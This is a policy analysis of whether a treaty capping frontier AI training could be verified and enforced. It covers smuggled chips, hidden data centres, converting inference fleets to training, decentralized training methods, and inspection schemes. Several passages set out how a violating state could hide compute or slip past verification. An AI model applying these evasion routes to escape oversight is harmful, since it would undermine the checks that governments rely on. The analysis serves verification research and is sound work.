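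Chip smuggling is the best available test of how many chips can evade a government that is trying to control them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's compute. The low end is based on indictments and investigative reporting, which alone point to nearly 300,000. That is about 1.4% of world production, almost the whole share expected to be lost under Plan A, and the median is more than twice as much.

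Smuggled chips may still be findable, since many may sit in ordinary commercial data centres, which China would have to declare and which American agencies might find anyway. But these chips can't be traced through the sales records used in the second step of the search. Finding them would take intelligence work or China's cooperation, and the plan has to work without trusting China.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably spot facilities above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. In the analysis they rely on, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above that size and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that this evidence is thin, because it comes from a single study that didn't account for owners trying to hide their sites. Once they allow for deliberate concealment, they can't rule out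 hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a site at the upper end could complete a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in four months. Intelligence agencies may do better than open research, but outsiders don't know by how much.

The smallest data centres that satellites can reliably find hold more than six hundred times MIRI's limit of 16 chips. Worldwide there are somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, the power of about 100 H100s. No one could inspect every site above 0.1 MW often enough to matter. The problem also gets worse as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite a rise in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site filled with new chips three years from now would hold the equivalent of 40,000 H100s instead of 10,000.

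Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for dangerous training falls. Tracking new chips is easier because only a few companies make them. If tracking works, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins, and a secret project would have only the chips that search missed.

Ordinary phones and computers are also uncounted. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. A government might conceivably commandeer that many, but it could hardly do so in secret.

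### Why the absolute number matters

Scher and colleagues argue that finding old chips matters even if new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. The formula supports this. If 300,000 chips go uncounted and the monitored stock then grows tenfold, the hidden share falls from 1.5% to about 0.15%, but the hidden chips can still finish a 10^27 FLOP run in eleven weeks.

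How much hidden chips matter depends on what everyone else is allowed to train. Under Plan A, licensed laboratories keep advancing with far more compute, and Kokotajlo argues that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with them, so the project's share of the world's compute is a fair measure of the threat. Under the MIRI draft, nobody may train above 10^24 FLOP, so a project with 300,000 hidden chips would be the largest training programme in the world. The case for counting chips in absolute numbers is therefore strongest under MIRI's own proposal.

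The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade for the hidden 1.5% of the world's chips is the time needed to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage over rivals, not to complete one large training run. That would take many runs and a long programme of experiments, and Kokotajlo holds that the speed of AI progress depends heavily on compute. If a company with a tenth of the world's chips could get there in eighteen months, and progress were proportional to compute, a project with 1.5% would need ten years.

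Those inputs are invented, and the result depends mostly on the assumption of proportionality. If ideas matter more than chips, a small secret project is at less of a disadvantage. Plan A would also help it by requiring laboratories to publish how they train their models. But the project would have to hide its staff and power supply for ten years, and its chips would wear out.

### Wear and obsolescence

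The H100 went on sale in 2022, so nobody has ten years of experience of how such chips fail. The failure rate matters a lot, even under simple assumptions. If a hidden stock lost 10% of its chips each year and could get no replacements, about 35% would still work after a decade, and the stock would have done about 62% as much computation as one that never wore out. If it lost 20% a year, about a tenth would still work, and it would have done about 40% as much.

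Wear on this scale would slow a covert project but not stop it. Most of the computation happens in the early years, while most of the chips still work, so chip failures offer little protection against a violator who moves quickly. They offer more against a government that keeps hidden chips running for years as insurance. In either case, they protect the other parties only while tracking stops new chips from replacing the failed ones.

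An obsolete chip runs as fast as it did when new, but it costs more to run than newer chips. If performance per watt keeps rising 1.6 times a year, a five-year-old chip will use about ten times as much electricity as a new one for the same work. A commercial owner would probably retire it, but a government building a secret stock might want it. An agreement that lets the industry keep making better chips will therefore produce a steady supply of discarded ones, which inspectors would need to track until they are destroyed. If the agreement instead freezes chip design, old hardware stays competitive and owners have less reason to discard it.

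### Rebuilding the chip industry

Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world had scrapped its AI chips and the industry that makes them, but they cite no evidence for this.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A country starting from nothing would have to reproduce all of these capabilities.

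Past projects give some idea of how long that takes. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, four and a half years later, even though it was the world's most experienced manufacturer and its suppliers were intact. Developing EUV lithography took longer. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers did not use the machines in mass production until about 2019. A second attempt would probably take less than thirteen years, because the country would know that it could be done and might have the published science, old machines to study and some of the original engineers. It could also build factories and machines in parallel. Still, a decade is a reasonable estimate for a country that has to recreate everything at the leading edge.

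Few violators would need the most advanced chip factories. Chinese firms already make AI chips without EUV machines, which export controls have kept out of China. These chips lag behind Nvidia's best, but a violator would need far fewer chips than the market does. About 63,000 H100-equivalents could do 10^27 FLOP in a year, so 315,000 domestic chips would be enough if each were a fifth as fast as an H100. A country that kept older factories running to make chips for cars and household electronics would have much of the workforce and equipment it needed, and might resume making AI chips in perhaps half the time it would take without them. To rule this out, an agreement would have to close a large part of the ordinary chip industry. TSMC's advanced lines, for example, make phone processors as well as AI chips.

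A rebuilding effort would at least be hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think frontier AI chips can't be made in secret today because the factories are too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. Other governments would probably see construction long before the first chip was made, giving them years instead of weeks to respond. But the decade applies only if the scrapping was nearly complete. A state that had held back 300,000 H100s could begin training at once.

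## Turning inference and cloud capacity to forbidden training

Existing models would stay in service under the MIRI draft, so Scher and colleagues would have inspectors first determine whether each chip is running an old model or training a new one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on lessons from arms control, places AI clusters somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to see and have one purpose, and fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The number of chips in a country's inference fleet overstates its breakout capacity, because not all of them could train well or start quickly.

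### What training needs that inference does not

A model writes an answer one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, it processes the text so far in a run called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The chips used for training then combine the changes they have calculated before starting the next step.

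Training a model takes much more memory than running it. A chip that serves a model holds the weights, at one or two bytes each, and some working data about the conversation. A chip that trains it also holds a proposed change for every weight, computed in the backward pass, and running averages of past changes. In the standard method, the total is about 16 bytes per weight. Two H100s could hold a model with 70 billion weights for inference, but training it would take at least 14.

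Inference also tends to use less precise numbers than training. Operators often serve models with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, because small rounding errors seldom change an answer. Training adds up a great many tiny changes that coarse rounding can erase, so developers have mostly used 16-bit and 32-bit formats. The difference is narrowing. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model largely in an 8-bit format.

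Training and inference differ most in the links they need between chips. During pre-training, chips have to update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Many recent models also divide their weights into groups called experts and use only a few for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so every layer requires an exchange among all those chips. Nvidia links the 72 chips in its GB300 rack at 1.8 terabytes a second each, about 18 times the speed of each chip's connection to other racks.

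Text output needs almost no bandwidth compared with training. If 128 chips each generated 1,000 tokens a second, their combined output would be about 4 megabits a second, which a home internet connection could carry. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 by the ordinary method would take 5,000 years over home connections of 60 megabits a second.

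### Which inference hardware can train

General-purpose GPUs can run both inference and training, and a small part of an inference fleet is enough to exceed a low limit on training compute. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion weights on 11 Nvidia racks. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned compute at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP over about three months, nearly three times the MIRI draft's limit. The racks hold 792 chips and draw roughly 1.4 MW, far below the 10 MW that satellites can reliably spot. A fleet of 100,000 such chips could run 126 projects of this size at once.

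It is harder to judge whether chips built only for inference could be used for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Etched's Sohu as examples. An engineer has described using Inferentia for training, but other designs fix the order of operations so rigidly that they may be of little use for it. Limited memory can also be an obstacle. Groq's first chip has about 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits needs about 600 chips for inference and nearly 5,000 for training.

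The speed penalty depends on the chip's design. If a chip trained at a quarter of a GPU's speed, a four-month run would take sixteen months. A state might still accept that delay, and it could assign many engineers to reduce it. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inference-only chips would reassure other governments only if manufacturers deliberately made them bad at training. They expect this to take one to four years.

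### Training over distant sites

An inference fleet is usually spread across many data centres, built where the owner could find power or customers. Until recently, this dispersal would have made most of the fleet useless for a single large training run.

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces the traffic. Every site holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for a fixed number of steps on its own share of the data. The sites then compare their copies with the shared starting point and average the differences:

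Δ = average over sites of (old weights − site's weights)

new weights = old weights − α · Δ

α sets how far the shared model moves, and in practice the method also carries over some of the previous movement. Synchronising once every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 500, and in the original experiments it reduced quality only slightly. Later versions send the weights in pieces while training continues and store the differences in fewer bits.

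Start-ups have used these methods to train models over the ordinary internet. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s in 14 places, and Nous Research has been training Consilience with a different method. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run to date, in which up to 20 participants each supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The table compares these runs with Marin's. The FLOP figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the usual rule of six operations per weight per token.

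| Model | Weights | Tokens of text | Approximate FLOP | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 sites |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | many sites |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | up to 20 sites |
| Marin 535B | 535 billion, 23 billion used per token | 18.75 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | 11 linked racks |

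Training spread across distant sites loses efficiency while the sites wait for one another. In the INTELLECT-1 training run, chips spent about 82% of their time computing. The figure for Covenant-72B was 94.5%, because participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold and needed 70 seconds to exchange them after every 20 minutes of work.

A second loss occurs because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the model learns less from each operation. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend held up to 10,000 sites, training would need six times as many FLOP. The next table applies the same trend to 100,000 H100s doing a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take about four months at one site.

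| Sites | Extra compute needed | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 months |
| 8 | 1.5 times | 6 months |
| 64 | 2.3 times | 9 months |
| 500 | 3.4 times | 13 months |

The last two rows go well beyond what anyone has tested. They may also be too pessimistic, because *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports matching single-site results with eight separate groups of chips, for models of up to 9 billion weights. The method lets groups work at different speeds and can mix chips of different generations. Google DeepMind (2026) says it used the method to train a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

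The resulting models vary in quality. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects on which guessing scores 25%, Lidin and colleagues measured 67.1% for Covenant-72B and 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text in a conventional data centre. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and an early version of Consilience 24.2%. Covenant-72B did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests, and the two models learned from different data, so the comparison is rough. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have liked in 2023 or 2024 but might find old-fashioned now.

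Epoch AI thinks training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible but does not expect it this decade, because it doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips. Projects that train over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year, against five-fold for frontier training, but in late 2025 the largest active network had about a three-hundredth of the throughput of a frontier data centre. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak rate. A great power breaking out openly would already have the chips and would only need to solve the engineering problems.

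With dedicated cables, the loss could be very small. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP over 23 sites joined by 4,800 km of fibre. Communication would add at most five days to a 100-day run, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Laying that much fibre after a breakout began would take a long time, but companies have commercial reasons to lay it now. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on links between distant data centres. An agreement signed after these links are built would leave them in place.

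In theory, sites without such cables could still train a trillion-weight model. At 4 bits per weight, the differences they exchange would total 500 gigabytes, which a 5-gigabit-per-second link could send in about 13 minutes. Sites that synchronised every hour or two could tolerate that delay, although nobody has publicly shown the method working on a model of that size.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

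Pre-training looks different from inference, but reinforcement learning partly resembles it. *ReFlow* (2026) divides reinforcement learning into two stages: generating large numbers of answers, which is inference, and adjusting the weights with a backward pass. The cycle then repeats with the new weights, so earlier answers are of limited use and new ones have to be generated.

Measurements of how much of reinforcement learning goes to writing answers vary widely. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% of the time for a maths model and 84% for a coding model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% at 32,000 tokens or more. *SortedRL* (2026) gives 70% of computing resources at 16,000 tokens. Gholipour and Assuncao (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49% of the time over the first 60 steps of a smaller experiment and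 58% with longer reasoning. The length of the answers explains much of the difference. The high shares also include idle time, because in the older systems chips that finish early wait for the longest answer.

These are shares of time, and generating text takes up a much smaller share of FLOP. A forward pass takes about half as many operations as a backward pass, but generation is slow because the chip has to reload weights from memory for every token. If an agreement counted only FLOP, generation could be a third of the total while occupying most of the chips. Negotiators would have to decide whether to count it at all, and leaving it out would exempt most of the hardware in a large reinforcement learning project.

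Conversion is also easier because only the backward pass needs tightly linked chips. Ordinary inference machines anywhere can write the answers used in training, receiving new weights from time to time and sending back text. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, this way, using more than 800 machines. The machines that wrote answers used four times as much compute as those that trained the model. At that ratio, a violator with 100,000 chips would need only 20,000 in a linked cluster. Some answers would come from a version of the model a few steps out of date, which the method tolerates.

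Generating synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, looks even less like training. 10,000 inference chips generating 1,000 tokens a second each would produce nearly a trillion tokens in a day, almost as much text as Covenant-72B trained on. The same applies to distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger one's answers. In both cases, an inspector watching the chips would see only a model writing text. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain abilities by spending more compute on each answer, without a new training run.

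### How long a conversion would take

Developers already move chips between inference and training. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that it reduces its inference service at night, when demand falls, and uses the spare machines for research and training. The service used 278 eight-chip machines at its busiest and about 227 on average, which left about 400 chips free on average. Running at half their peak speed, 400 chips would pass the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about six days.

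Converting a whole fleet takes longer, and the time depends on the owner's starting position. These are rough estimates for 100,000 chips or more:

| Fleet | Main work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer's GPUs, already well linked | Stop the service and start a prepared job | hours to days |
| GPUs with slow links between racks or sites | Adapt scattered-training software and test it | 2 to 8 weeks |
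| The same GPUs with a new network | Install switches and cables | 2 to 4 months |
| Inference-only chips | Write training software, if the design allows it | 6 months or more |

The third estimate has a rough upper bound of 122 days, the time xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took in 2024 to put 100,000 H100s into a former factory in Memphis. Rewiring an existing data centre should be no harder, provided the parts are available. Copying the training data would add little time. Marin's 18.75 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, fill about 75 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit link could copy in 17 hours. Collecting and cleaning the text takes much longer, but a former developer would already have the cleaned text.

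Software is less predictable. The Marin team had to write its own program for spreading the model's experts over many chips. It also trained four smaller models first, using about 1% of the planned compute, and found an instability that could have ruined the main run.

Conversion time matters most when the forbidden threshold is low. One hundred thousand chips can perform 10^25 FLOP in two days, so a month of preparation would account for most of the breakout time. At a threshold of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same chips would need four months of training after that month of preparation.

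If providers converted all their inference capacity to training, customers would notice within minutes. Businesses in many countries now depend on AI services, and no government could explain away a sudden, lasting shutdown of its main providers for long. Other parties to the agreement might therefore learn of an open breakout before training began, which would give them the conversion time as extra time to respond.

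A partial conversion would give a much weaker signal, because users are used to slow responses at busy times and an owner can train on chips that would otherwise be idle. Douillard and colleagues tested this kind of arrangement for ordinary commercial reasons, using a simulated day-night cycle. When extra chips raised capacity four-fold for part of the run, training took 38% less time with no clear loss of quality. A government that did forbidden work this way at a declared site would not be in breakout or sneakout in the strict sense. Converting services with no outside customers, such as the internal services of armies and intelligence agencies, would give no signal at all.

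### Rented capacity

Many AI developers, from universities and start-ups to the largest laboratories, rent the chips they train on from cloud companies. OpenAI uses Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic uses Amazon and Google. A firm that wanted to use rented chips for forbidden training would need its provider to miss the violation or go along with it. A state would have this problem only with foreign cloud providers.

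Small violations would be cheap. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, a run of Marin's size would cost about $7 million, and a customer could split the order among several cloud providers. Each provider knows how many chips a customer has, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. It usually doesn't know what the chips are computing, because providers promise customers privacy and newer chips can hide the contents of their memory even from their owner. Daley calls a run divided among companies or countries an accounting and attribution problem, because no single provider would have the full record.

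The United States has tried to make providers check who their customers are. In January 2021, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules for verifying the identity of foreign cloud customers. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large models. The department proposed a rule covering both in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later, leaving the 2021 order in place. Providers would also struggle to comply with the department's November 2026 rules on remote access without knowing who their users are.

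Identity checks would do little about networks in which no single company rents out the computers. The Covenant-72B training run accepted anyone with suitable hardware. Lidin and colleagues could count only account numbers, of which there were at least 70, and some may have passed from one participant to another. However, the participants exchanged their updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, a large internet company, so even this network relied on an ordinary business.

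### Telling the workloads apart

An inspector allowed to read all the code on a chip could tell what the chip was doing without any new technology. Few governments or companies would agree to this, because the code and weights are among their most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart compare several methods that would reveal less to inspectors.

Measuring power use from outside is the least intrusive check, but a state could disguise training by accepting a modest slowdown, perhaps 20%. The method becomes stronger if inspectors see the code once, record the power use of chips running approved work, and later look for departures from that pattern. Operators could also keep a full record of what their chips did, so that a trusted data centre can repeat samples of the work and compare the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this second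 method is one to five years away and would require building a data centre that both sides trust.

According to the report, limiting bandwidth is more promising. Inspectors would divide a data centre into pods of about 128 chips with fast links inside each pod and very slow links out. Cameras and special network equipment could enforce this without access to any code. The pods could still serve text, though probably not images or video.

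Covenant-72B has made the right bandwidth limit for pods harder to choose. Its participants trained with 110 megabits a second of upload bandwidth and 500 of download, while a pod generating 128,000 tokens a second needs about 4. A limit of 10 megabits a second would still separate the two, but the margin is much smaller than it was with ordinary training methods, which needed thousands of times more bandwidth. A bandwidth limit also doesn't prevent training that fits inside one pod. At the pace of the Marin run, 128 chips would pass the post-training limit in three weeks and the 10^24 ban in about seven months.

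Reinforcement learning poses a different difficulty because, in one stage, the model sends out text just as a chatbot does. However, a model in reinforcement learning receives new weights after each training step, while a model serving the public normally keeps the same weights for weeks. A device that checked whether the weights had changed could therefore detect reinforcement learning without revealing the weights. It would not detect the production of synthetic data, which uses a fixed model.

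Such a device would need to be secure against the state that owns the chip. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose sealing a guard processor in with each AI chip. Rival governments would design the processor together and jointly oversee its production. Inspectors would take random devices apart. If they sampled one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one device from a batch of 1,000 sabotaged ones. Scher and Thiergart think a version that sits beside existing chips could be ready in under two years.

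Whatever the method, inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a site's work. In a month, 100,000 chips at half speed perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. A run of 10^24 FLOP is 0.8% of that, and one of 10^23 is 0.08%. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time to rule out the larger violation and more than 99.9% to rule out the smaller one.

Counting chips is easier than classifying the operations they run, much as nuclear inspectors find it far easier to count sealed fuel rods than to measure plutonium handled in bulk. Japan's plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel has a design capacity of about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A measurement error of 1% would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the IAEA adds cameras, seals and its own instruments to the bookkeeping.

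IAEA inspectors can also catch violations after the fact. They wipe surfaces at civilian enrichment plants for uranium dust, and a few particles enriched beyond the declared level can expose past work. But a chip that has trained a forbidden model keeps no trace of it once its memory is cleared, so monitors would have to catch the training while it was happening or rely on records that the operator could not alter.

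More access would reduce the uncertainty, but Daley argues that it would also give states more to lose by agreeing. Records detailed enough to prove compliance could reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, where its bottlenecks are, and how fast a state could mobilise its compute. States would respond by restricting access, which would give their rivals more reason for suspicion. Daley recalls that in 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban while Washington asked for seven. Neither number was based on the science of detecting explosions, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests, which inspectors would have had to check on site.

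## Algorithms, code and model weights that remain

Inspectors who counted every chip and knew what each one was running could work out how much computation a country could perform, but not how much a dangerous model needs. That amount falls every year as researchers improve their methods and training data. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes F FLOP today will take F ÷ r^t FLOP after t years.

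Take a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size below which satellites start to miss sites, and a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today. At half of peak speed, the cluster would need 6.3 years. A later start, with better methods, makes the run much shorter:

| Start of the run | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| After 1 year | 2.1 years | 13 months | 11 weeks |
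| After 2 years | 8 months | 9 weeks | 2.6 days |
| After 3 years | 12 weeks | 11 days | 2 hours |

The cluster would finish soonest by waiting to start until the run would take 1 ÷ ln r years, because until then each month of waiting shortens the run by more than a month. Including the wait, it would finish 2.7 years from now at r = 3, 1.9 years at r = 6 and 1.2 years at r = 30, all less than half of the 6.3 years the run would take if it started now. The calculation assumes that other people keep improving the methods and that the cluster's operators learn of every improvement.

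Algorithmic progress also weakens legal limits on computing hardware. Scher and colleagues assume r = 3 and conclude that the cluster size inspectors have to monitor must shrink threefold a year to keep the same capabilities out of reach. Their limit of 16 chips would have to fall to a single chip in two and a half years, or in ten months at r = 30. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is a main reason their draft restricts research as well as training. They also worry about sudden jumps in progress. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress.

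### How fast the requirement falls

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which starts from a formula for a model's error in predicting text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N the number of weights, D the amount of training text, and E the error that would remain no matter how large the model and its data were. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues treated better methods as if they increased N and D a little each year, and looked for the growth rate that best fit the errors of models from 2012 to 2023. The study covers only pre-training. Its 95% range runs from 1.5 to 64.

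*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts test results from many models on one scale of capability, C. It assumes that C = k · log F + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of a developer's methods and data. The yearly rise in b implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range of 2 to 50. The weak point is k, which the researchers estimated from 12 models, all in Meta's Llama families.

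MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, it tracks the least compute any model had used to reach that score by each date. The median trend is a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is nearly 60-fold. The author's guess for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

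Much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. MIRI's estimate covers the period when reasoning models arrived. These models gain a great deal from post-training, but MIRI's compute figures mostly exclude it. Its method is also sensitive to errors, because a model whose compute is underestimated looks unusually efficient and sets the trend. An inefficient starting model likewise makes progress look faster than it was. One of the steepest trends starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band of scores with much less compute, a gap too large for a week of new discoveries to explain.

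In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 drove the result. The author removed both models and got 44 and 16. The critic withdrew the objection but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and reasoning models spend more compute on each answer instead of on training.

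Both then forecast the compute needed, by late September 2026, to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025. The author expected 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP and the critic 3 × 10^23. Either figure is well below the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24, so a signatory could have trained, with approval, a model that would have been illegal to train a year earlier.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the lead author of the two lower estimates, raises his best guess to about 10 times a year for all training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence shoddy. One of his studies assumed that all laboratories always had equally good methods, and a critic calculated that this could overstate growth by up to nine times. Prices suggest a lower figure. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) finds that the cost of running a model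 at a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, of which better algorithms account for a factor of about 3.

### Catching up and going first

MIRI's estimate measures how quickly a capability becomes cheaper after someone has reached it. It doesn't measure progress at the frontier, which is how much better the best model would become if compute stayed the same. Followers have an advantage over the leader because they know the goal is reachable, learn methods from publications and former employees, and can train on the leader's output. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months.

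The right value of r therefore depends on whether the forbidden capability already exists. If a treaty makes its parties give up existing models, a violator trying to rebuild them is catching up, and rates of 10 or 20 are plausible. Nobody has built superintelligence, so a violator aiming for it would have no one to copy. Critics who apply r = 30 to that case make a halt look weaker than it is.

Code and written recipes spare a violator many experiments. Even the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can learn from stronger rivals, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

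### What a pause would do to the rate

A cap on training would probably slow progress, because some improvements help more in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an experiment by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that Ho describes, compared transformers with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000 times. Most of that saving comes from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Much of the progress that researchers have measured may therefore come from old ideas that became more useful as runs grew, and a cap would stop those gains.

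Large experiments also show which ideas work. Ho points out that training in reasoning would probably not have helped a model as small as GPT-2, and that many methods work in small tests but fail in big ones. But the extrapolation is bold, since the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and the MIRI draft would still allow approved runs a million times larger.

Training data would keep improving under a cap. Ho thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from cleaner, more targeted and increasingly synthetic training text, and from better reinforcement learning tasks. Models have improved over the past year with little growth in training compute, which fits that view. This work depends more on people and inference than on very large training runs.

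Suppose a pause cut the rate from 6 to 2. After three years the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 8 instead of 216, and the hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need more than nine months for its run instead of 11 days. But a low rate measured during a pause could be misleading, because researchers limited to small runs might find methods whose value appears only at scale. A state that broke out openly with a million chips would then get the benefit of those methods all at once. Under Plan A the rate would probably stay near today's, because licensed laboratories would keep training large models and publishing their methods.

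### Weights and the starting point

A violator without a leading company's weights would start from the best open-weight model, one that its developer lets people download. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index and Epoch's estimates of training compute show how little compute followers have needed to catch up, though the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

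| Model | Released | Weights | Training FLOP | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute.

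How far open models lag behind the frontier depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, though some private testers may have used degraded copies of the open models. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, the gap moves in cycles, widening when one laboratory finds a new method and narrowing as others work out what it did. If an agreement were signed just after such an advance, open models would be more than four months behind.

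Distillation, which trains a "student" model on a stronger model's outputs, is one way open developers close the gap. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that it cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably less than ten across a broad range of skills. The saving is smaller for smaller students. On a test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion weights per token, scored 71.5%, while a student with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Students also tend to be weaker at recalling facts.

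Distillation needs little text. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens. If 10,000 inference chips each generated 1,000 tokens a second, they would produce that much in under seven minutes. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, which the same chips could generate in less than three hours.

Companies can limit distillation by keeping their strongest models to themselves, but anyone who steals or retains the weights avoids the lag. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit link can copy in about 13 minutes.

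### AI that helps to build AI

Strong models can also help with research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025, contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, added code that would have taken very high effort. A year later the share was about 8%. These figures cover only code output at one company. Training better models also takes ideas and experiments, which may not have sped up as much. In April 2026 Ho thought the advantage frontier companies gained from using their own models in research was noticeable at most, and expected it to grow within a few years.

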